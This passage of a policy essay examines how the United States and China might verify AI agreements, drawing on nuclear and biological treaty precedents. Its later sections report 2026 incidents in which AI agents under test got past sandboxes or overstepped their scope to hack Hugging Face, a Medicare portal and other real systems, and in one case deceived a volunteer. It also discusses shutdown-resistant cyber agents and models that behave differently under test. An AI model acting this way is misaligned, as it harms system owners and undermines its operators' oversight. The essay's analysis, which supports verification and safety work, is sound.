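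RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the parallel to AI and suggests that the United States may again want to help its competitors be safer for its own sake. It also finds that, in the nuclear case, contact between technical experts can be critical to later cooperation. But it warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable, and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and work instead on risk management procedures or incident reporting.

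Bucknall and colleagues are more optimistic about technical work, at least on methods for verifying claims. The nuclear precedent supports their optimism for some techniques more than others. An emergency power cut for a data centre resembles a permissive action link, since it does nothing to improve the models that run there. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a poor match, because it also makes the model more useful, including to an army. It might also be harder to share safely than the simple early nuclear locks, because explaining it could reveal how a company trains its models.

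A state could send its rival a design for an off switch and still not know whether any of the rival's data centres used it. The nuclear locks are therefore a much weaker precedent for confirming that a rival is safe than for helping it to be safe.

### Why dual-use technology is hard to limit

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, which creates a dilemma for states that want to limit a technology's military use without losing its valuable civilian use.

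Dual use also makes cheating harder to detect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a deal in which one state agrees not to arm and the other monitors it. In each period, a secret weapons programme succeeds with probability λ, and everyone learns of it. If it has not yet succeeded, the monitors notice it with probability τ, so the chance of discovering cheating is λ + τ(1 − λ). Ignoring the model's discount on later periods, the deal can hold if this chance, multiplied by the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, is at least the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of the attempt.

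As an invented example, let λ be 0.2, the weapon be worth 35 points and the attempt subtract 1 point. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 35 − 1, or 6 points. If the cheater would forfeit a reward of 10 points, cheating must come to light at least 60% of the time, which requires τ to be at least 0.5. A weapon that looks like a civilian product lowers τ. A weapon that a state can build quickly raises λ and, if the weapon is valuable enough, also raises the amount of monitoring needed.

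More intrusive inspections can raise τ, but inspectors may learn things that would help their own side in a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. A deal requires a level of inspection that exposes cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than honour the deal, and sometimes no such level exists.

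Iraq before the 2003 war is one of their cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Governments that could not check for themselves took this obstruction as a sign that the programmes continued. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited their largest warships, since spies could count those without inspections.

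Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power, because warships are large and look unlike civilian ships. A military cyber agent built to spread and resist being stopped is close to the worst case for an inspector. It is a set of files that an engineer can copy in moments, and it may resemble an agent that a security company uses to test its clients' defences. The computers that store it may also hold a list of the foreign networks it targets and the flaws it uses to enter them. A rival who saw the list would repair the flaws and the weapon would stop working, so the owner would have a strong reason to refuse the inspection even if it was obeying the agreement.

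Shutdown is a harder question for such an agent because its owner wants to be able to recall it if it spreads to a hospital or an allied country, but doesn't want the enemy to be able to stop it. An enemy who discovers a recall signal can use it too, so a cyber command might decide to build an agent that nobody can recall. A built-in expiry date would avoid the need for a signal, but the operation would have to end on a fixed day, and the owner would have to trust that the agent could not alter the date.

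The model gives a much more hopeful result for self-enforcing properties. If a state gains nothing by dropping a property, the expected gain from cheating is zero or less, and the deal can hold even without monitoring. Inspections can then be lighter and expose fewer secrets, because they don't need to deter cheating. But the model covers only states that cheat on purpose, not a company that wrongly believes its off switch works. A light inspection might miss such a mistake.

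### Should an agreement exempt military systems?

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to exclude military AI from the agreement. Each government could then promise that the off switches on its commercial models work, without discussing its cyber weapons.

Coe and Vaynman's analysis lends this approach some support. They expect inspections to carry few security risks at sites owned by civilian firms with no role in defence or internal security, and much greater risks at military-owned sites. An exemption would also remove the main contested cases from the table above. Military leaders, who might otherwise block the whole agreement, would have less reason to object.

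Commercial and military AI are difficult to separate because the same companies serve both markets. *Demonstrating Restraint* reports that the American government gave AI awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. It also cites research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, a private firm's laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Beijing may doubt a line that Washington draws between commercial and military AI in a treaty, and Washington has similar reasons to doubt one drawn by Beijing.

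If either government may classify any model as military, a military exemption could also leave the agreement covering only the models each government chooses to include. Governments would be most likely to exempt their most capable models, since those have the greatest military value. Yet a military agent that escaped its operators could do as much damage abroad as a commercial one, and perhaps more if its designers had trained it to hide.

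Exempting military AI systems from inspection would do less harm than exempting them from the promise that AI systems can be stopped. Each state would promise that its armed forces could also stop their systems, but would let the other side inspect only commercial sites. The other side would have to take the military promise on trust. That may be tolerable for systems that obey their commanders anyway, because the government has its own reasons to keep its word. But an unverified promise gives little assurance about a cyber agent that works better without an off switch, and negotiators would do better to admit that the agreement does not cover such agents.

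### The November understanding on military decisions

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent reported an understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. This is the closest the two countries have come to a rule for military systems in general. In the interview quoted by The Straits Times, Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which would be true if each country would keep people involved without being made to.

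A state is worse off when its rival's forces act without human judgement, since a machine's error could start or widen a war. But both sides' forces have reasons to want systems that act this way. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. On 30 September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities, according to a November 2026 Epoch Times story by Timothy Frudd. These facts show that both militaries value speed, and waiting for a person takes time, but they don't show that either military means to remove people from its decisions.

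The understanding is therefore at best reciprocal. If acting first decides battles, it is contested, because a side gains most from dropping the human check when its enemy keeps it. The answer also depends on which decisions require human approval. Political leaders want to keep the power to start a war or launch a nuclear weapon for themselves, so they would mostly follow a rule about those decisions without outside enforcement, although a weaker state might automate its retaliation. A rule that a person must approve every shot fired by a drone would be much harder to keep in combat.

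Bessent's narrower wording covers only major military actions. It is easier for both armed forces to accept, and it leaves out the uses of AI that tempt them most. In effect, it exempts any military action that a government does not consider major.

Compliance would be hard to confirm under either wording. A software change may be all it takes for a drone that waits for an operator's approval to proceed without it. An inspector who found an approval button could not tell whether the operator had time to think before pressing it. Liao worries about this kind of nominal control, and says that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

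Domestic law could provide some evidence, since a government that breaks its own statute risks a dispute with its legislature and courts. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgement in the US military's use of AI, but Congress has not passed them. Liao also says researchers still have too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war, and negotiators would need them to decide which military actions count as major.

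## How precisely must a property be stated before a treaty can rest on it?

"Major military actions", the phrase Bessent used after Shenzhen, would make a poor treaty term. A good term leads both sides to the same answer when they look at the same evidence. Some arms control terms do this well and others barely do it at all. Comparing them suggests five tests:

- The term names something that people can observe, such as the weight of a material, and not an intention.
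- It contains a threshold or has a clear yes-or-no answer.
- If someone breaks the rule, the parties can tell which state has to answer for it.
- The wording still makes sense after the technology has changed.
- Each side can let the other check compliance without exposing its secrets.

Suppose two governments start with a promise that AI systems will remain controllable. Nobody can observe controllability directly, so they might promise instead that every data centre they have reported to each other can cut the power to its AI chips within ten minutes of an order. An inspector with a stopwatch could check this without examining any AI model. The government that reported the data centre would be responsible for any failure, and the rule would still apply to next year's models. But the new promise is easier to check because it covers less than the original. For example, it would not affect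 a copy of a model running on an unreported computer.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to "prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and 150 kilotons is equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) puts the limit at roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The largest Soviet test had released about 50,000 kilotons. The limit was useful because both governments could accept it and measure it. It did not separate dangerous weapons from harmless ones, since a 140-kiloton warhead can destroy a city.

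The treaty also made clear who was responsible for a breach. The limit applied at any place under a party's jurisdiction or control, so each state answered for explosions on its own territory. The word "prevent" meant that a government could not escape responsibility by blaming someone else within its borders. An AI agreement could use the same wording for data centres. It would work less well for an agent that attacks a foreign network through computers its operators have rented in a third country.

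According to the Arms Control Association, the parties check yields through seismic monitoring, hydrodynamic measurements and on-site inspections. Seismic instruments detect the ground shock from far away. Hydrodynamic instruments sit close to the explosion and record how fast the shock wave spreads through the rock, so the testing state has to let foreigners onto its test site.

Even an exact limit leaves room for argument if the measurement is rough. Suppose a seismic estimate may be wrong by a third in either direction. A lawful test of 150 kilotons could be measured as 200, and a forbidden test of 200 could be measured as about 133. The treaty's history shows how much the method of measurement can matter. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* records that neither country ratified the treaty for many years, although each announced separately in 1976 that it would observe the limit in the meantime.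 The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after the two sides had agreed on additional verification provisions.

Nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as excavation, also had to be addressed. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, an American government text of 1976, explains that Washington had delayed ratifying the weapons treaty because it would have been incomplete without a second treaty on peaceful explosions. Designers could learn something about warheads from a device used to dig a canal, and an observer abroad would detect the same shock from a civilian explosion as from a weapons test.

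The negotiators spent 18 months on the second treaty and applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion. Under the text reproduced by the National Academies, a group of explosions could together exceed the limit only if the other side could identify each one separately. The parties also agreed on a statement listing activities that did not count as peaceful. They still had to discuss purposes, but a state that detected a 300-kiloton explosion did not have to work out what it was for.

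### Figures outside the treaty text

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, which would need further processing before use in a weapon, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Reactor fuel enriched to 4% contains that much in 1,875 kilograms of uranium.

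The significant quantity is a figure used to set goals for inspectors. People often describe it as the minimum needed for a bomb, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* calls a mistake. A state that secretly diverted 7 kilograms of plutonium to a weapons programme would still be breaking its obligations, even though that is below the significant quantity.

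The IAEA publishes the definition in a glossary. The 2001 edition states that it has no legal status and that nobody should use it to settle disputes over definitions (IAEA, 2001). The next edition dropped some terms and added others that had come into use over the previous two decades (IAEA, 2022). This arrangement keeps the legal duty in the treaty, which is hard to change, and the technical vocabulary in a document that experts can revise. An AI agreement could also put its definition of a frontier model in a separate document, since a definition written into the treaty would be out of date within a year or two. The two governments would then have to decide who may revise the definition and what happens if one of them rejects a revision.

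A property can also be stated as a precise number that nobody can observe. The American one-point safety standard concerns the conventional explosive that surrounds a warhead's nuclear core. If an accident sets off that explosive at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Showing this by trial alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million trials without a failure, so engineers have to infer it from calculations and a limited number of experiments. A rival would need the warhead's design to check the inference, which makes the standard nearly useless between two countries, although it is useful within one.

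A rule that an AI model may disobey at most one in a million shutdown orders would raise the same statistical problem. Software trials cost much less than warhead trials, but three million of them would prove little if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to make or keep germs and toxins unless a peaceful use, such as developing a vaccine, justifies both the kind and the amount, but it sets no numerical limit. It covers these agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it still applies to organisms engineered with techniques nobody had in 1972.

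The same wording makes a breach hard to establish. A laboratory that grows anthrax bacteria may be testing a vaccine or preparing a weapon, and much of the equipment would look the same. The convention has no verification system, so inspectors have no standing right to look. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while American officials suspected a weapons laboratory. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged only in 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak.

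Inspections might not have settled the matter either. Inspectors could have counted fermentation tanks, but without agreement on how many a vaccine programme needs, they would still have been arguing about intentions.

| Test | 150-kiloton limit | Significant quantity | One-point safety | Biological Weapons Convention, Article I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Yes, from ground shock | Yes, by weighing and analysing material | Only by inference | Agents yes, purposes no |
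| Threshold or clear answer | 150 kilotons | 8, 25 or 75 kilograms | Four pounds of TNT; one in a million | None |
| Attributable | Yes, by territory | Yes, by inspected site | Yes, by owner of the warhead | Often disputed |
| Survives technical change | Yes | Yes, experts can revise it | Yes, for warheads of this general type | Yes, very well |
| Checkable without exposing secrets | Mostly | Mostly, at civilian sites | No | Difficult |

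### Thresholds and purposes in AI rules

A threshold gives the parties a fact to agree on but may miss the danger. A rule about purposes covers what the parties fear, including dangers that nobody foresaw, but it requires each side to judge the other's motives. The Biological Weapons Convention has this weakness, though the objects it forbids are at least physical. Several phrases in the Beijing red lines, such as a ban on AI that would "unduly" increase its power, have the same weakness, and what they forbid is not physical.

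The best-known threshold for AI is the amount of computation used to train a model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, Scher and Thiergart use a limit on large training runs as one of their example rules. They choose it partly because it breaks down easily into things inspectors can check. They accept that the size of a training run is only sometimes a guide to risk, and they expect better algorithms to make the limit harder to police.

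If developers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a run one-eighth the size of a treaty's computing limit would produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. A kiloton, by contrast, is the same amount of energy today as it was in 1974. A computing limit therefore needs an expiry date or a procedure for lowering it. Each reduction brings more data centres under inspection, including some that do ordinary commercial work.

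*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also separates verifying a property from judging whether that property makes a model safe. Inspectors might establish beyond doubt that a model scores below some mark on a test of dangerous knowledge, but whether that score makes the model safe needs its own analysis. States could therefore fully verify compliance with a treaty that fails to make their models safe.

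Some Chinese scholars doubt that nuclear history is the right guide. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), describe two mistakes. One is to group AI and nuclear technology together as disruptive technologies and ignore how differently they work and cause harm. The other is to treat the United States and China as a repeat of the Cold War, which leaves out everyone else. Both criticisms are reasons not to copy numbers from nuclear treaties or assume that only two states need to sign, since a developer in a third country can publish a powerful model too. They are weaker objections to the five tests, which concern what any two parties need to agree that one of them has broken a rule.

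### Which facts about AI could inspectors check?

Baker and colleagues split verification into confirming that what a state reports about its computing is true and confirming that it has left nothing out. Their working paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, covers rules on models, data and code when a developer uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Under most such rules, inspectors must know which model a developer trained or ran before they can test whether it has the promised properties.

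The first step is to monitor declared facilities, the data centres that a state has reported to the other party. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors visiting them, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. States could start doing this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world, with the delay indicating roughly how far away each chip was. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds means the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. This method requires no visit, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret digital key could fake its answers from somewhere else.

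Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for hidden data centres. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow them from the factory. Data centres are a less reliable target because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. Several sites with 5,000 chips each might together carry out a run that none could manage alone.

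Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can track how they are used. A facility with 10,000 chips running for 90 days has 21.6 million chip-hours available. If it declares work that used 20 million and inspectors confirm the declarations, 1.6 million remain unexplained. If the agreement forbids secret training runs of more than 2 million chip-hours, this facility could not have carried one out by itself. Two such facilities together would have 3.2 million unexplained chip-hours, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across all facilities.

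To check the declarations, inspectors can re-run a random sample of the work and compare the results. If 5% of the records are false, re-running 60 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 1% are false, inspectors need to re-run about 300 for the same chance. These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false record, and it might not. Baker and colleagues say that it is an open problem how to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. Inspectors would also need a computer cluster that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", because the re-run uses the developer's own model and code.

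Limiting the connections between chips would reveal less. Training across several sites requires moving very large amounts of data between them, but answering users' questions requires moving little. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with one another but only slowly with the outside. The group could still serve customers, but it could not efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access to the site and only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would not have to see any code.

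### How ready are these tools?

Baker and colleagues organise the methods into six layers, each largely independent of the others:

| Layer | How it works | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined compare the traffic between chips with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
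| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers re-run part of the declared work | Somebody has to build and install the sensors and the trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people are in on a secret and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
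| National intelligence | Each state gathers information through its own agencies | Outsiders find the results hard to check |

They argue that states could verify compliance with any one layer if they built it fully, and that combining several would compensate for the weaknesses of each. No state has built the complete set. They think the three hardware layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure improve substantially. The three layers that rely on people could give some assurance with relatively little preparation.

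Scher and Thiergart reach a similar view. They wrote in November 2024 that most of the methods they examined would need years of research, though they thought developers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor for existing chips in under two years. They still consider many agreements checkable at short notice, because physical access can often replace missing technology. That conclusion assumes strong political will, and two governments that have not yet settled how an incident hotline will work are far from exchanging resident inspectors.

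Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The more cautious view seems right for a state-run project. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret training run could face prosecution for espionage, and a small, carefully chosen team might include no one willing to take that risk. Whistleblowers are a greater danger to a government that needs thousands of people to keep quiet, as a very large hidden data centre might require.

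Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could treat a state's refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself, as well as a reason to suspect a worse one. Treating it as a violation is safer than inferring a worse one, because a state may have other reasons to obstruct inspectors, as Iraq did before 2003. A procedural violation can justify a penalty without anyone having to guess what the state is hiding.

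All of these tools work best on large amounts of computing in known places. They would help establish which model a company trained and whether a data centre reported its work honestly. An escaped copy of a model running on a few dozen rented chips, or a small team adapting an open-weight model to help with a weapon, would fall far below the scale that Baker and colleagues consider.

### Red lines or graded levels?

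Supporters of red lines want governments to agree in advance on what AI must never do. More than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures signed a letter in 2025 urging binding international red lines, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI lethal autonomous weapons*. A fixed line is attractive for a treaty because both publics can understand it, and a government that crosses it cannot easily claim to have misread the rules.

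Liu Chong, by contrast, thinks AI is changing too quickly for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. He directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. He wants China and the United States to build a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes, starting with a shared vocabulary. Neither side would have to hand over core technology or model weights, and the arrangement should survive even if competition gets worse. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (2026), by the Korean journalist Choi Heon-gyu, summarised his argument on 30 September, citing the South China Morning Post.

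Liu's proposal is partly a bargaining position. He also wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks, arguing that many of the most advanced American models are closed to outsiders. But his central objection is serious, because a limit based on today's models may soon forbid something harmless or allow something dangerous.

Liu's questions for the two governments are more precise than his criticism of red lines might suggest. He wants them to decide together how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous, which behaviours count as security incidents, and when rising risk should make developers slow or stop training. Any useful answer would contain thresholds. A graded system has several thresholds instead of a red line's one, with a different response for each.

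Other Chinese experts and officials accept firm limits. Li Yan, who heads another institute at CICIR, wrote after the Washington summit that the two countries could set up risk warnings and incident reports and draw red lines around high-risk behaviour. At a November 2025 conference in Wuzhen, senior Chinese officials responsible for law and cyberspace called for precise legal "red lines and high lines" for AI (Jiang, 2025, *Officials call for legal 'red lines' to guide AI growth*). They were speaking at a forum on governing cyberspace through law, and a government may accept limits in its own laws that it would refuse in a treaty with a rival. Still, Liu's article does not show that Beijing rejects fixed limits.

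Brookings recommends timing similar to Liu's. The two governments would begin by regularly exchanging information and research on risks, without trading concessions, and would take up red lines only after this has restored some trust. The delay would be harmful if dangerous systems appeared before then.

An incident scale for AI agents could combine the two approaches. If an agent exceeded its permissions inside its developer's own network, the developer would record it. If the agent entered someone else's computer without authorisation, the government would have to notify the other side within 24 hours. If it copied model weights to an outside computer, the developer would have to stop the model everywhere. Each step depends on whether a particular event happened, and the last one works as a red line. The middle step resembles the trigger that Triolo proposed for the incident channel in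 VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The governments could revise the responses every year without reopening the whole agreement.

A scale from "moderate" to "severe" risk would be much weaker, because the two sides could disagree about the level just when they needed to act. Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), classifies AI issues by how risky they are and how easily people can identify the risk. He argues that actors who perceive the level of risk differently also differ in how willing they are to cooperate and what precautions they take. A graded agreement would do well to start with technical faults, because they are usually easier to identify than the effects of complex interactions or long-term, indirect harm.

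Liu's question about when to stop training is the hardest to settle this way. An intrusion is an event that leaves a record, but a model may become dangerous gradually during training, and no test measures that danger in a way both governments would accept. For now they could at most agree on measurable points, such as a set amount of computation, at which a developer must pause to run tests and its government must tell the other that the developer has done so.

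## What does confinement mean for AI agents that act on the open internet?

An AI agent can break into a foreign government's computer even if its model's weights never leave the developer's data centre. A promise to keep AI confined is ambiguous. It may mean that the weights stay on the developer's machines, that every running copy of the model stays on authorised hardware, or that the agent acts only within the scope its operator has authorised. The operator is whoever gives the agent its task, such as the developer, a customer or a testing laboratory.

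### One agent and three boundaries

An agent's work usually involves several computers. The first, in a data centre, is the only one that holds the model's weights. It runs the model on AI chips and produces text, including commands. A second computer carries out the commands. During training and testing this is often a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer that restricts what code a model can run and whether its actions affect the outside world. If the second computer has internet access, the commands can reach a third, which may belong to anyone.

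Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare public spending on medicines in ten countries. The agent may read public websites, spend up to $200 renting cloud servers and run its own analysis code on them.

| What the agent does | Do the weights stay in place? | Do all copies run on authorised hardware? | Is the action within scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a foreign health ministry's public page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
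| Rents a server abroad for $50 and runs a script on it | Yes | Yes, because the script is not the model | Yes |
| Rents a server for $500 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enters a closed part of the ministry's database | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starts an extra copy of its model on chips in the developer's data centre that nobody assigned to it | Yes | No | No |
| Copies the weights to the rented server but does not run them | No | Yes | No |
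| Runs the copied weights on that server | No | No | No |

The promises that the weights will stay in place and that no unauthorised copy will run can each be broken without breaking the other. The agent can also exceed its scope while both promises hold, which is the case that matters most to the foreign ministry.

"The developer's machines" also needs a definition, because developers often use other companies' data centres. The Chinese developer Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. If the phrase covered only machines the developer owns, the rule would forbid this ordinary business, so an agreement would do better to list approved places than to rely on who owns the computers.

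### What escaped in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased and existing models could hack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet, but they got onto it and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied part of it into a public dataset. They also took control of an application on another cloud platform, Modal, and of a research cluster at OpenAI itself. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

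Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the main break-in began. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. It learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

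Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that could have alerted it much earlier. One of its teams had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how much it mattered, and testing resumed. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

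The case closest to an incident between states took place in Australia on 19 June, local time, when an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The agent viewed non-public material, including aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The Australian government had not noticed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks later.

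After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic, another American developer, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a harmful software package that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to contact had noticed the intrusions.

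The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. A security alert exposed it on 28 July, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour.

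| Case | Boundary crossed | Who was harmed | Delay before the operator detected it | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Scope of action | Hugging Face, users of other online services, OpenAI | 8 days from the main break-in | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | Scope of action | Services Australia; no evidence of harm to patients | Up to 54 days | OpenAI to the agency, Albanese to the public |
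| Anthropic's tests | Scope of action | Three organisations and the owners of systems that ran the package | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| AISI's tests | Scope of action | No confirmed harm; a volunteer faced deception | Up to 3 days | AISI |

None of these accounts describes model weights leaving the computers where they belonged. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out, and AISI says that no agent escaped its sandbox. An inspector who checked only the location of the weights could have found nothing wrong at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI.

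The boundaries are still connected, so an agent that exceeds its scope is a warning about the other two boundaries even if it has crossed neither. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems, and an agent with enough such access might eventually reach a store of weights.

### Whose permission counts?

An agent's authorised scope could mean what its instructions allow, what its operator intended, or what the owner of the target computer permits. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was instructed to break into a fictional target, told it had no internet access, and given no limits on where to search. A misconfiguration had left the machines online. Under the literal instructions, Claude was arguably within scope much of the time, but it was outside the scope Anthropic intended, and the companies it attacked had not given permission.

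Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The distinction helps engineers decide what to fix. It also affects how much a government should worry about the next model, since a model that attacks because it misunderstands its situation may stop once it understands. In one of the three incidents, the model stopped when it realised its target was real, while an older model in another incident continued. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

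For a treaty, the best standard of confinement is whether the target's owner permitted what the agent did. The owner knows what it permitted and can say so without seeing the agent's instructions, which may be secret or, as in Anthropic's case, wrong. The operator's intention is the worst standard, because a government could always claim that an embarrassing intrusion had been intended as something else.

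The permission standard still needs a rule for failed attempts. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September that three other Australian bodies also had contact with the agent, and that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described these visits as "entirely normal". But according to the later documents, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A rule against unauthorised entry would not cover that attempt, while banning every attempt would produce a very large number of reports, because websites routinely refuse automated requests.

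An agreement must also say who is responsible for an agent's actions. In the AISI case, a British government body was operating American models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke out of an AISI testing environment, although it did not try to breach other companies' websites. If it had, blaming Beijing would have made little sense, because a British team had chosen the task and built the environment. Responsibility should normally fall on the state where the operator is based.

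### What publishing the weights does

Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the first two kinds of confinement. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall the copies or find out where they are, and anyone with enough chips can run one. A promise to run the model only on "authorised hardware" then either allows any hardware, and so restricts nothing, or sets a limit that nobody can enforce.

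When a developer publishes a model's weights, the model's actions can be only partly confined. Whoever runs the model decides what it may do, and the published weights do not include safeguards on the developer's servers, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who found that hackers had used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for publishing its weights, against organisations in 14 countries.

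After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had driven the attack and restricted researchers' access to it, according to updates that OpenAI (2026) added to its first announcement. It could do this because it held the weights. If it had already published them, it would have given up this control and could only have asked people to stop using the model.

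The same incident also supports the case for openness. Hugging Face used open models on its own systems to contain the intrusion and reconstruct what had happened. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that AI safety requires broad access to AI for "every defender, everywhere". He has a stake in this claim because Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but his company's use of them is good evidence that they help defenders. A government might reasonably decide that this benefit outweighs the loss of confinement for most models, but it could not then promise its rival that those models will stay confined.

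A developer can reduce the danger from a model before publishing it. Tencent and Moonshot both weakened the hacking abilities of recent models before releasing them, and Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. These steps change what the model can do, or how well its likely targets can defend themselves, but they do not confine it. A state would have to confirm them by examining the model's abilities instead.

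### Where do China and the United States stand on open weights?

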